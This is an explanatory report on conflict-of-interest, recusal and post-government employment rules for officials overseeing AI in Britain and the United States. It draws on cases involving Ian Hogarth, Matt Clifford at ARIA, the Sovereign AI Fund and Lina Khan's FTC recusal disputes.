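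MPs approved the Public Office (Accountability) Bill in July 2026, according to Markson (2026), in *Duty of candour*. It was still in the House of Lords on 26 November, according to the UK Parliament's progress page for the *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026). ExecProsec's *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, a campaign petition, gives 7 December as the date of the next vote. The old offence therefore still applies, and would still cover anything an official did before the change took effect.

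### Ian Hogarth's agreement

In June 2023, Ian Hogarth, a founder of the venture capital firm Plural, became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became AISI. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said he would sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them, but did not name the companies.

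A House of Lords committee asked for details that September. Munby (2023), then Permanent Secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), replied by letter that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement about his conflicts. She declined to publish it because it was commercially sensitive. DSIT later released the main terms in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025).

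| Company | Business | What Hogarth did with his shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier AI models | Sold them |
| Conjecture | AI safety research | Sold them |
| Lakera | Security tools for AI | Sold them |
| Faculty | AI consultancy | Sold them, although the department judged Faculty to be outside the taskforce's scope |
| Stability AI | Image-generating models | Kept them, but arranged to receive no personal financial gain |

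DSIT does not explain the arrangement for Stability AI. Hogarth might, for instance, have promised any profit to charity. That would remove the financial motive, but an investor may still want a company they backed to succeed. Such a promise would probably not be enough under section 208.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in, and not to share confidential government information with his outside businesses. The procurement clause alone would not have kept him out of a decision about how to test a Stability AI model. This limit hardly matters for most companies, because he had sold his shares in them.

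He remained a general partner at Plural while chairing the institute, but agreed to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. This recusal covers his private work, whereas section 208 restricts only what officials do for the government. The recusal reduces the risk that he would use what he learned about unreleased models to choose Plural's investments.

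The agreement does less about the risk that Hogarth would favour a company Plural already owned. In the United States, section 208 would treat Plural's financial interests as his own, so he would have to stay out of the institute's dealings with any such company or obtain a waiver, as David Sacks did for Craft Ventures. The British agreement instead relies on DSIT's view of which companies fall within the institute's scope. DSIT decided that several of Hogarth's other investments, and those of his wife, did not. It did not publish a full list of these investments, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was right.

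### Selling at a fixed price

Hogarth received what his shares were worth when he became chair in June 2023, regardless of their value when he sold them. DSIT says this was to ensure that he did not benefit from anything that happened after his appointment.

Suppose a new chair owns 10,000 shares in an AI company, worth £50 each on the day of the appointment, and takes nine months to sell them. The table shows what the chair would receive under three arrangements.

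| Share price at the time of sale | Ordinary sale | Price fixed at £50 | Price capped at £50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £200,000 | £500,000, if a buyer had already committed to pay it | £200,000 |
| £50 | £500,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| £200 | £2 million | £500,000 | £500,000 |

If the price rises to £200, the chair loses the whole £1.5 million gain made in office because of the fixed price, and keeps only the gain from before the appointment. The Pentagon official Emil Michael could keep everything his xAI stake gained while he was in office.

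A cap is slightly weaker than a fixed price. Under a cap, the official cannot gain from a rise but can still lose from a fall, and so has a financial reason to protect the company until the sale. A fixed price also removes this reason, but only if a buyer has committed to paying it. Otherwise, nobody would pay a fixed price of £50 for a share worth £20, and the fixed price would work in the same way as a cap.

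The buyer gains the £1.5 million that the chair gives up, by paying £500,000 for shares worth £2 million. If the buyer is a friend or business partner, they might return the favour once the chair leaves office. The published terms do not identify the buyers of Hogarth's shares. Naming them would be a simple improvement, as would offering such shares first to a charity or the government.

Setting the starting price can be difficult too. When Matt Clifford became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in January 2025, his terms allowed the use of a company's latest valuation if it was less than 12 months old. An AI company can multiply in value in that time, so an official might also lose gains made before the appointment, which is hard on the official but favours the public.

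### Matt Clifford's terms

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups. He was Rishi Sunak's representative for the 2023 AI Safety Summit and led the review behind the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan before advising Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer.

DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out his terms as adviser. They define a "scope" of companies with a significant part of their business in AI development, model training, safety tools, digital skills or computing infrastructure. During the appointment, Clifford agreed:

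- to make no new investments within the scope
- to stay out of decisions to buy or sell such investments
- not to change the size of his existing holdings without the Permanent Secretary's written agreement
- to stay out of every public procurement decision
- not to change his interests in certain funds that gave him more than about £2,500 in any one company

These terms mostly froze his portfolio. A freeze stops an adviser from trading on confidential plans, but the adviser can still gain if their advice makes existing holdings more valuable. His February 2025 register listed direct investments in 40 companies, including Helsing, which makes AI for defence. If he asked to sell a holding, the Permanent Secretary could decide whether he should keep any gain made since his appointment.

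Faculty was the exception. Clifford had to make "reasonable endeavours" to sell his shares in it, for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement. If he could not sell them within six months, he and the department would decide what to do next. By February he had sold them all.

The terms also required him to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest. Unlike section 208, they did not distinguish between particular matters and broad policy. A strict reading could have kept him out of much of the work he was appointed to do, since a plan to expand computing capacity could affect several of his companies. Someone had to decide case by case how strictly to read the terms, and the register does not record those decisions.

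Some restrictions continued for ten weeks after the appointment ended. Clifford could not take part in investment decisions, give investment advice to Entrepreneur First, or advise its companies within the scope. Entrepreneur First could not invest in companies within the scope that he had advised or coached since his appointment. The Permanent Secretary could release him early by confirming in writing that he had no commercially valuable confidential knowledge of policy in the relevant area.

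The ten-week restriction is short. If an adviser learned in their last week about a data centre subsidy due to be announced six months later, the restriction would end about four months before the announcement. But when Clifford left, he had to discuss with the Permanent Secretary how any confidential knowledge might affect his investments. During the appointment he needed the Permanent Secretary's agreement to take any new job, but none of the published conditions limited which employer he could join afterwards. In 2026 he took a job at Anthropic while chairing the research agency ARIA, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*.

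### Non-financial interests and the missing entries

Clifford's terms also barred him from taking part in a matter if a non-financial interest "might suggest a danger of bias", a phrase close to one that English judges have used when reviewing official decisions.

Clifford's register lists a family member who was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research organisation, and had been on secondment to DSIT. If the department had considered giving the centre a grant, the clause could have required Clifford to stand aside. The US impartiality rule covers the employer of an official's spouse, parent or child, but not of a brother or sister. The British clause does not list which relatives count and is not limited to matters with specific parties, so it could apply to more situations, but it gives advisers less guidance on whether it does.

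In January 2025, Democracy for Sale reported in *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* that Clifford's public register of interests omitted his seat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund focused on AI. He had joined the board in June 2024, a month before he began work on the action plan. The register also omitted a stake of about 12 percent in the health technology company Accurx, which Entrepreneur First held for Clifford and other investors. Accurx had earned at least £27 million from the National Health Service in four years.

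Clifford answered that the Hakluyt role was unpaid, that he had attended no board meetings, and that he had never worked on health policy relating to Accurx. Democracy for Sale understood that he had told DSIT about these interests and that the department had left them out. If so, the fault was mainly the department's, though the Board Members' Code requires appointees to declare relevant interests publicly, not just to the Permanent Secretary. The February register listed Clifford as an unpaid director of Accurx but did not list his stake.

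### Institute staff and secondees

Hogarth and Clifford had individual agreements because of their large portfolios. Munby wrote that the department's normal conflict-of-interest procedures applied to everyone else at the taskforce. An engineer at the institute who owns Microsoft shares would declare them to the department, which could ask the engineer to sell them or could assign the Microsoft work to a colleague. As with the confidential US form, the public would not normally see the declaration. The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests* (2024) does include publication requirements for senior civil servants' second paid jobs.

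People on secondment to a department usually remain employees of the organisation that lent them, so the department has to write the duties of a civil servant, such as confidentiality and declaring interests, into the secondment agreement. Britain has no statute like section 208, which treats the home organisation's financial interests as the researcher's own during an IPA assignment. Whether a secondee from a think tank can work on a grant to that think tank depends on the agreement and the manager.

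The published terms for Hogarth and Clifford mostly cover companies, investment funds and relatives, and neither set mentions philanthropic funders. A department that borrowed a researcher from a nonprofit with one main donor could ask about the donor, and a clause like Clifford's on non-financial interests would give it a reason to ask.

### The head of the Sovereign AI Fund

Suzanne Ashman's appointment in May 2026 to lead Sovereign AI's £500 million fund raised a more direct conflict, because her job is to choose companies for public investment. She had spent a decade as a venture investor and was a former general partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude (Sovereign AI, 2026). She is also the daughter-in-law of the former prime minister Tony Blair (Kleinman, 2026).

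Two parliamentary questions followed on 13 May. One, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), was about how the government had assessed her venture capital roles and personal connections. The other, also reported by Parallel Parliament, was about how it had ensured that political connections did not influence the choice.

The technology minister Kanishka Narayan replied that Ashman had been the strongest of more than 60 candidates in a five-stage competition, and that ministers had no part in the decision. This reasonably answers the question about favouritism. On conflicts of interest, Narayan gave only a general assurance of recusal, which Sovereign AI repeated in August.

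That leaves out what an outsider would most want to know, which is whether Ashman kept a right to a share of the profits from her old funds. Former venture capital partners often keep one for years after they leave. If she did, she could gain when the Sovereign AI Fund invests in a company that LocalGlobe already owns. She chairs the committee that makes individual investments up to a set limit, so someone else would need to chair it for that decision. The committee reports monthly to the board of a government-owned company, so others could notice a problem, but only if they know what she owns.

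The declaration that Sovereign AI published in August has a heading for Ashman's interests but lists no companies or funds. Ashman is a civil servant with direct control over investments, yet she had to disclose less than Hogarth and Clifford, who held part-time public appointments. The difference seems to follow from the type of appointment and is hard to justify by the size of the risk. The fund could at least publish the names of the companies from which she is recused.

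### Jobs after government

The Business Appointment Rules cover the jobs people take after leaving government. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until it closed on 13 October 2025 (ACOBA, 2025). Former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, Sir Laurie Magnus, and the Civil Service Commission advises on the most senior officials (Civil Service Commission, *Advising on exits*, 2025). Departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves.

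The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) set different requirements by seniority.

| Former post | How long the rules apply | When an application is needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretary or director general | Two years | For any new job | The Prime Minister, on the Commission's advice |
| Other senior civil servant | Two years | If the job meets one of seven triggers | The department |
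| More junior civil servant | Usually one year | If the job meets one of the triggers | The department |

Special advisers have to apply for approval to take any new job, unless it is with their political party. Permanent secretaries normally wait at least three months before starting a new job, and people at the top level generally may not lobby the government for two years.

The triggers include official dealings with the new employer in the past two years and access to its competitors' commercially sensitive information. An AISI engineer who has tested Google's models and wants to join Anthropic would probably meet at least one. The department could approve the move, impose a waiting period, or bar the engineer from some of Anthropic's work for a time. It can also consider paying the engineer during a waiting period. A long wait without pay would be a strong reason for an engineer not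 to join the institute.

Sunak and Liam Booth-Smith, who had worked for him at Number 10, both went through ACOBA's process to join Anthropic in 2025. In its *Advice Letter* on Booth-Smith, ACOBA judged that more than eleven months and a change of government had reduced the value of what he knew. In its *Advice Letter* on Sunak, it noted a reasonable concern that his appointment could be seen to offer Anthropic unfair access and influence. Sunak confirmed that he would not advise the company on specific UK policy matters.

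The rules have weak sanctions. Grant Shapps, a former defence secretary, had permission to chair the start-up Cambridge Aerospace if he kept to civilian work. In April 2026 the government announced a contract to buy the company's interceptor missiles. Shapps said he had played no part in the contract, and resigned. Magnus found that he had failed to uphold the standards expected in the rules, and published the letters between them, according to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards' *Correspondence* (2026). Publication can damage a former minister's reputation, but would matter much less to a little-known engineer.

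ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, warned as she left that moving its work to other bodies was not enough. She called for simpler, stronger rules and more commitment from departments, according to *The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025). Departments matter most for AI because they decide the cases of nearly all the people who test the models.

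## Recusal in practice and when it is not enough

Emil Michael, Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford all promised to stay out of government decisions that affected certain companies. Officials need other people's help to keep such a promise, because a senior official receives papers from dozens of colleagues, many of whom have never seen the official's ethics agreement, and a meeting about data centres can turn to one company within minutes.

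### Keeping an official away from a matter

Under the US regulation on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, an official recuses by not taking part in the matter. The recusal has to be in writing only if an ethics agreement requires it, if an ethics official or the person who assigns the work asks for it, or if the official is senior and looking for an outside job.

A written record is still often sensible. In one of the regulation's examples, an Assistant Secretary of the Interior owns a holiday property next to land that the department may add to a national park, which would raise the property's value. Assistant Secretaries decide their own assignments, so the main danger is that their staff will bring the matter to them, and the official can tell staff in writing not to do so.

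Busy officials may need a fuller system, called a screening arrangement. *Recusal Obligation and Screening Arrangements* (Potts, 1999), written when Potts was director of the Office of Government Ethics, gives agency ethics officers practical tips on advising employees about recusal.

The official and the ethics office start by listing the people, companies and matters to avoid. For an AI company, the list should include its products and the firms that resell them. A list that mentions Anthropic but not Claude could miss a contract under which a cloud company supplies Claude to the department.

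A gatekeeper, such as an assistant, then checks everything addressed to the official against the list. The Department of the Interior's *Guidelines for Gatekeepers* covers phone calls, letters, meeting requests and assignments from the official's superiors. The gatekeeper sends anything on the list only to a designated substitute, without discussing it with the official. If unsure, the gatekeeper asks the ethics office.

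A recused official's substitute should report to someone else on the matter, because close supervision counts as taking part. The official's deputy may be a poor choice. Deputies who know that their boss owns shares in a lab can guess which decision the boss would like, and the boss may have a say in their next promotion. A substitute from another office, or the official's own superior, would be more independent.

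The last part is a record of when the recusal began, what it covers, who the substitute is and what the gatekeeper has diverted. An official who stayed out of a matter may need this record to prove it years later.

Screening by company name works well for contracts and tests of a particular model but badly for general rules, because a draft standard for frontier developers may not mention any company. The gatekeeper would have to know enough about AI policy to see that the official's lab would gain from the standard, and many assistants who do this screening don't.

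### The football regulator

In 2025, while Keir Starmer was Britain's Prime Minister, his recusal from decisions on the Football Governance Bill failed, although nobody disputed that he needed to recuse himself. The bill set up an independent football regulator, and Starmer had accepted hospitality from football clubs and the Football Association. In autumn 2024 he had agreed with Sir Laurie Magnus, the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, to stay out of decisions on the bill.

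In April 2025 Starmer nevertheless received a note about the Culture Secretary's plan to appoint David Kogan as the regulator's first chair. Asked whether he was content, he replied that he was supportive. In 10 Downing Street's *Letter to Sir Laurie Magnus CBE* (2025), he called this "an unfortunate error" and said he had replied on the basis that the Culture Secretary had already made the decision, which was legally hers.

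Two months after the note, Starmer and Magnus discussed two donations Kogan had made to Starmer's 2020 campaign for the Labour leadership. They widened the recusal to cover the appointment, but Starmer had already given his view.

The original recusal may have been too narrow. It covered decisions on a bill, so a gatekeeper reading it literally could have let through a note about an appointment. Whiffen (2025), in *Late recusals*, an article for the anti-corruption group Transparency International UK, suggests that it should also have covered the appointment of the regulator's chair, since the bill created the regulator. A recusal from "football regulation" would have been clearer. An AI adviser who is recused from a bill on model testing could face the same problem when a colleague asks who should lead the new testing body.

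The Culture Secretary also stepped aside late, handing the final decision to another minister almost a month after she approved Kogan as the preferred candidate in April. The Commissioner for Public Appointments found that she had broken the appointments code by failing to declare £2,900 in donations from Kogan.

Magnus (2025) called Starmer's involvement "regrettable" and welcomed the internal review Starmer had ordered into how Number 10 manages recusals. The problem was probably wider than Number 10. Whiffen cites a National Audit Office study of six departments that found missing declarations and "no record of agreed mitigations". Gatekeepers can't enforce mitigations that aren't recorded. None of the six departments automatically checked political donations for conflicts.

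### Matt Clifford at ARIA

In 2026 Matt Clifford's plan to hold two jobs at once raised the harder question of whether recusal could work at all. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, since July 2022. In September he took a job at Anthropic leading its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* describes the job as full-time. He intended to remain ARIA's chair.

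| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials learn that Clifford intends to join Anthropic |
| August | The Interim Permanent Secretary agrees measures to manage the conflict |
| 2 September | Clifford's new job becomes public |
| 4 September | Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, writes to the AI minister |
| 6 September | Clifford decides to resign from ARIA, and he announces it the next day |
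| 18 September | The science minister sets out stricter terms for a handover period |
| 6 November | The handover is due to end |

Under the August measures, Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and there would be safeguards against his using ARIA's information to help the company. The science minister, McDonald (2026), described the measures in a letter to Onwurah and wrote that his department had kept them under review to see whether they left Clifford able to do his whole job.

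Onwurah did not think recusal was enough. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she wrote that much of the research ARIA funds is "AI-related or AI-enabled" and that keeping the chair would create a "clear conflict of interest". She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant for recusal.

Anthropic responded to the criticism by saying that it had agreed the arrangement with ARIA and the business ministry, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on procurement and spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers. Anthropic said that Clifford had neither taken part in the commercial discussions nor seen them. ARIA's executives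 had handled them with outside lawyers, behind an "ethical wall" that barred sharing information with him. ARIA's spokesperson said that the ministry had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed robust safeguards. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, which relays these accounts from the news site Sifted, notes that nobody alleged any impropriety by Clifford and that no evidence suggested it.

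This is a good answer for the licence, since the chair of a research agency has little reason to get involved in buying software. It is weaker for the rest of a chair's work, which normally includes leading the board's discussions of strategy and helping to oversee the executives who do the buying. An ethical wall around the licence talks would make no difference if the board were debating whether to spend more on AI and less on climate science.

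Clifford said he was resigning so that his new job would not become "a distraction" from ARIA's work, while The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Both could be true. The Business and Science Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, according to Times Higher Education. For those two months Clifford would hold both jobs, as he had originally planned, but on the stricter terms in McDonald's letter:

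- He should stay out of decisions that could influence the AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly.
- He should not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA should not share sensitive information about the sector inappropriately.
- ARIA should agree no partnerships with Anthropic during the handover.
- He should not use his position to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
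- He should consider whether Anthropic's public positions might conflict with his duties at ARIA, and raise any concerns early.

ARIA also had to report to the department every two weeks on any use of these measures, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board on them.

The ban on partnerships goes further than recusal. If Clifford had only recused himself, a colleague could have negotiated a partnership with Anthropic. Under the ban, ARIA could not have one at all, so its chair's new job restricted the agency as well as him. That is tolerable for two months, but it would be strange for a full term, because ARIA would be giving up partnerships with a leading AI company to keep a particular chair.

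The word "disproportionately" also leaves a lot to judgement. If the board considered a programme to make AI chips cheaper, every developer would gain, so Clifford could argue that he was free to take part. But the largest buyers would gain most, and someone would have to decide whether that made Anthropic's benefit disproportionate.

A second committee, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, pressed the government on its reasoning. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Reynolds what criteria the department had used, whether it had considered how the arrangement would look to the public, and whether it would publish its assessment. He asked for a reply by 11 September. In a letter to Onwurah a week after that date, McDonald addressed some of the same issues. He gave the date on which officials found out and said that they had followed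 the code for board members of public bodies. He did not include the assessment or the criteria, or answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough, but he said that he had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts.

### The American test for too much recusal

US regulations partly answer Onwurah. Under eCFR's *Prohibited financial interests*, an agency may forbid an employee to hold a financial interest if the employee would have to stay out of matters so "central or critical" to the job that their ability to do it would be "materially impaired". The agency may also forbid the interest if its mission would suffer because it could not readily give the work to someone else.

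The rule's main example is an Air Force employee who owns $33,778 of stock in an aircraft engine manufacturer and is up for promotion to a job developing a new fighter. The employee could not make decisions about the fighter's requirements while owning the stock if those decisions would affect its value. The Air Force can require the employee to sell the stock before the promotion instead of accepting a recusal. The same stock would not create a conflict if the new job were buying uniforms.

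The test covers some unpaid posts as well as investments. In another example, an employee of the Bureau of Land Management is vice president of a foundation that protects wild horses and routinely comments on rules for federal grasslands. The bureau may require the employee to give up the unpaid post before taking a policy job. By the same reasoning, an agency could ask an official whose new job was to write AI testing standards to leave the board of an AI safety nonprofit that often comments on those standards.

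If the agency tells an employee to sell, the employee normally has at most 90 days and must stay out of the affected matters in the meantime. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, the "central or critical" test also applies to employees looking for an outside job. In each case, the agency has to decide that the recusal has become excessive. The rule allows but does not require an agency to demand a sale.

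### One developer out of four

Suppose Elena works at a government centre that tests models from four developers, A, B, C and D. She owns $60,000 of unlisted shares in A and has no waiver. Other agencies use the centre's results to decide which models to buy, so a good result is worth money to a developer.

| Elena's work | Share of her time | Can she do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing A's models | 10% | No |
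| Comparing all four developers | 30% | No |
| Designing the tests used in the comparisons | 20% | No |
| Testing B's, C's and D's models separately | 30% | Only if the results do not feed into a comparison |
| Training and administration | 10% | Yes |

If the centre tested each developer separately and never compared them, Elena would have to give up only the work on A. A colleague could take over that tenth of her job, and nobody would have much reason to make her sell.

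Comparisons change this because marking down a competitor helps A, as it would with rival bids for a contract. Elena therefore has to stay out of every comparison that includes A, and she has now lost 40 percent of her work.

Designing the tests is a problem too, because picking tasks that A's models happen to be good at would raise A's position in the ranking. Adding test design brings the total to 60 percent.

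Whether Elena can still test the other three developers depends on how the results are used. In one of the regulation's examples, a National Institutes of Health employee sits on a panel choosing a library's computer system. The employee and their spouse own most of a computer company that has not bid for the contract, but one of its competitors has. The employee can stay on the panel because any effect on their own company is "at most indirect and speculative". Elena could therefore test a model from B to help B find its weaknesses. But if B's score goes directly into a ranking alongside A's, her test is part of the comparison, and her holding in one of the four companies would then recuse her from 90 percent of her job.

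The regulation does not set a percentage at which the agency should step in. The importance of the work an official misses matters more than the hours. Missing even one decision a year may badly impair an official's ability to do the job if it is the decision the post exists to make. Once Elena cannot work on comparisons or test design, the centre should clearly tell her to sell the shares or give her a different job.

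The centre also has to consider the combined effect of recusals across its staff. Suppose it has ten testers, of whom two have ties to A, two to B, one to C and one to D. Eight can test A's models, which is plenty, but only four can work on a comparison of all four developers. Each of the six recusals might look harmless when an ethics officer approves it, yet together they could leave the centre without enough people for its most useful work. The rules help a little, because employees who are likely to receive assignments they can't accept should warn their supervisors in advance.

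An agency can avoid some of this by issuing its own regulation to ban a whole class of investments. For a testing centre, banning shares in any frontier developer would be simpler than working out each tester's recusals. The ban would put off some candidates, particularly those whose shares are hard to sell, but they would know the terms before accepting the job.

A ban on shares does not address conflicts from past employment. If Elena had sold her shares and left A six months ago, the agency would have nothing left to make her give up. The centre would still have to find her other work until a year after she left A, unless an ethics officer authorised her to take part under the impartiality rule.

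### Clifford under the same test

The case against Clifford's staying at ARIA is less clear by the American standard than the reaction in Parliament suggests. ARIA funds research in fields from neurotechnology to climate science, and another board member could have chaired discussions of AI, so Clifford might have kept enough of the job to do it properly. The main counterargument is Onwurah's point that much of ARIA's research involves AI. The answer depends on how many board decisions would have affected Anthropic.

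But the American test measures only the work that an official would miss. Part of the objection to Clifford's two jobs concerned the inside knowledge and government status he would bring to Anthropic, which had little to do with ARIA's votes. A chair learns what the agency plans to fund before its competitors and suppliers do, and would still know it in the other job. A foreign minister meeting Anthropic's head of international affairs would also have been meeting the chair of a British government agency. The handover terms addressed both problems but relied on Clifford's restraint, because a gatekeeper at ARIA can control which papers reach him and cannot check what he says in a meeting abroad.

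A better answer to Onwurah would therefore extend the American test. Recusal is not enough when it removes the central work of a post or leaves nobody suitable to do it. It is also not enough when the problem comes from holding two positions at once, whatever decisions the official avoids. In that case the official has to give up one of them. Clifford gave one up within a week of announcing the Anthropic job, although the government then asked him to hold both for two more months.

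## What the law says about officials with strong prior views

Officials can sell shares or resign from a board, but they cannot give up their opinions while in office, and US ethics rules do not require them to. In a note to the impartiality rule, the Office of Government Ethics explains that nothing in the rule suggests employees should stay out of a matter "because of their political, religious, or moral views".

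The same rule covers organisations in which an official is active, and people mostly join organisations whose views they share. The two provisions are consistent because an organisation matters only when it is a party to the official's work or represents a party. Suppose two officials think that AI companies should stop building more capable models, and one of them chairs a committee at a nonprofit that campaigns for this. If the nonprofit applies for a federal grant, the committee chair should stay out of the decision, but the other official can take part. The chair, unlike the other official, has a duty to the nonprofit and a personal stake in its success.

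The note limits only the impartiality rule. A company that thinks an official has already decided against it can also go to court under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, which includes an impartial decision-maker. How impartial the official has to be depends on whether they are making a general rule or judging one company.

### Making a general rule

In a November 1977 speech, Michael Pertschuk, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that television advertisers exploited children's credulousness and that sugary foods might harm children. Five months later the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection and antitrust law, proposed restrictions on television advertising aimed at children. A federal court then removed Pertschuk from the proceeding at the request of trade associations.

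The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that order in 1979 in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission*. It held that a court should disqualify someone from making a rule only on "clear and convincing" proof that they have "an unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome.

Judge Edward Tamm, who wrote the main opinion, compared rulemaking with legislation. Congress itself could have restricted the advertising, and nobody could have disqualified a senator for campaigning on the issue before the vote. Congress had instead given the job to the FTC, whose members also need to discuss policy with the public.

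Tamm also distinguished adjudicative facts from legislative facts. Adjudicative facts concern particular parties, such as what a company did, when and why. Legislative facts are general claims that help officials choose a policy, such as whether young children understand that an advertisement is trying to sell them something. Legislative facts usually mix evidence with prediction, so an official can hardly discuss policy without taking a view on them. Pertschuk's claims were legislative. He had made them before the FTC proposed the rule, and had ended his speech by calling for an open-minded analysis.

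A second judge, Harold Leventhal, added that an agency would have no reason to propose a rule unless it was already worried about something. This is the best argument for the test. But to fail it, an official would almost have to announce that no evidence could change the result.

### Judging one company

Tamm had applied a much stricter test in 1970 to a case against a single business. The FTC had accused a finishing school of misleading advertising, including a claim that its courses qualified students to be airline stewardesses. A hearing examiner listened to 52 witnesses over 16 days and dismissed the charges. The FTC's staff then appealed to the commissioners.

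While the appeal was pending, FTC chairman Paul Rand Dixon gave a speech criticising newspapers for the advertisements they accepted. One of his examples was an advertisement about "becoming an airline's hostess by attending a charm school". He did not name the school, but the commissioners, including Dixon, later ruled against it on six of the thirteen charges.

In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Tamm wrote that the test is whether "a disinterested observer may conclude" that the official has to some degree judged the facts and law of a particular case before hearing it. The court cancelled the FTC's order and told the commissioners to reconsider the case without Chairman Dixon. His vote had not been needed for a majority, but the court excluded him because nobody could measure his influence on the others.

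Tamm thought that a public statement could keep an official from changing their mind after seeing the evidence. This can happen even to an honest official, which helps explain why the appearance of prejudgment is enough to disqualify an official in these cases.

In an earlier case, decided in 1966, another appeals court held that Dixon should not have judged several drug companies because he had investigated the same conduct while counsel to a Senate subcommittee. An AI researcher who investigated a developer for a nonprofit could face the same problem after joining the agency that has to rule on the findings.

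### Lina Khan, Amazon and Meta

Lina Khan became chair of the FTC in June 2021, after arguing for several years that the largest technology companies had too much power. She had been legal director of the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group, and had helped lead a congressional investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Amazon soon asked for her recusal from antitrust investigations of the company, and Facebook (now Meta) made a similar request two weeks later.

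Rodriguez (2021), Facebook's paid expert, argued in *Expert Declaration of Professor Daniel B Rodriguez* that due process required Khan to step aside because she had already reached conclusions about the facts and the law. The objection was to her opinions rather than her finances. Stephen Gillers, an ethics scholar at New York University, disagreed, saying in a report carried by the television station WHDH that having a point of view and expressing it forcefully was not a basis for recusal.

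In August 2021 Khan voted to file a revised lawsuit accusing Facebook of running an illegal monopoly. Facebook asked Judge James Boasberg to dismiss it, partly because of her vote. He refused, comparing her role to a prosecutor's. A prosecutor is allowed to think that a defendant broke the law, because someone else will decide the case. He also found that Facebook had not alleged any personal animosity separate from her views on antitrust law.

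The next dispute was harder because Khan would have been a judge. In 2022 the FTC challenged Meta's purchase of Within, which made virtual reality fitness apps. It brought the challenge before its in-house tribunal, where the commissioners make the final decision. Meta argued that Khan wanted to block all its acquisitions, whatever their merits. In a 2018 interview she had said that if Facebook announced another acquisition, she hoped the FTC would look at it closely "and block it".

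The other commissioners voted 2–1 to let Khan take part. The FTC's *Order Denying Petition for Recusal* gave several reasons. Her remarks predated the deal and mostly concerned social networking, so they were not about the same "particular case". Since she took office, Meta had completed other acquisitions that the FTC had not challenged. Lawyers for an advocacy group do not necessarily hold every view they argue for. The ethics rules did not support recusal either, because Meta had not alleged that anyone with whom Khan had a covered relationship was involved.

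Commissioner Wilson replied in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* that Boasberg had ruled only on Khan's role as a prosecutor, and that the cases about Dixon were the closest precedents. Wilson cited a 2017 letter Khan had signed, which urged the FTC to stop Facebook from merging with potential competitors or with makers of promising new products.

The precedents supported the majority in one important respect, because Dixon had spoken about a case already before him and Khan had not. But the majority's distinction between social networking and virtual reality is less convincing, because a hope that the FTC would block Facebook's next acquisition applies whatever Facebook buys. Khan had also written on Twitter in 2020 that Facebook was repeating its old strategy in virtual reality.

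The FTC's top ethics official, Lorielle Pankey, had advised Khan to stand aside. In an August 2022 memo quoted by The Washington Times (2023), she expressed "strong reservations" about Khan judging the case. But Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejected Ethics Advice for Khan Recusal on Meta Case* (2023) reports that Pankey also concluded that Khan's participation would not be an ethics violation and left the choice to her. MLex's *FTC defends ethics official who held Meta stocks* reports that Pankey owned Meta stock when she gave this advice, and that the FTC defended her. Unlike Khan, who had only a record of opinions, Pankey therefore had the kind of financial tie that ethics law was written for.

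Khan did not have to judge the deal. Fortune (2023) reported that a federal judge refused to block it while the in-house case continued, and the FTC then dropped that case. The FTC later lost its monopoly lawsuit against Meta as well, because Judge Boasberg found that Meta's apps now competed with TikTok and YouTube, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Amazon also failed to keep Khan out of its case. The FTC sued the company in September 2023, and a judge let the federal claims proceed a year later, according to Fortune (2024). Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* shows that the parties were still fighting over documents in July 2026, more than a year after Khan left the FTC. In both lawsuits the FTC had to persuade an independent judge, which is a good safeguard against an official who was convinced from the start.

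### Apparent bias in Britain

The main British test comes from *Porter v Magill*, a 2001 ruling by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. A decision is unlawful if a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. An earlier version of the test referred to a "real danger" of bias, much like the clause in Matt Clifford's terms.

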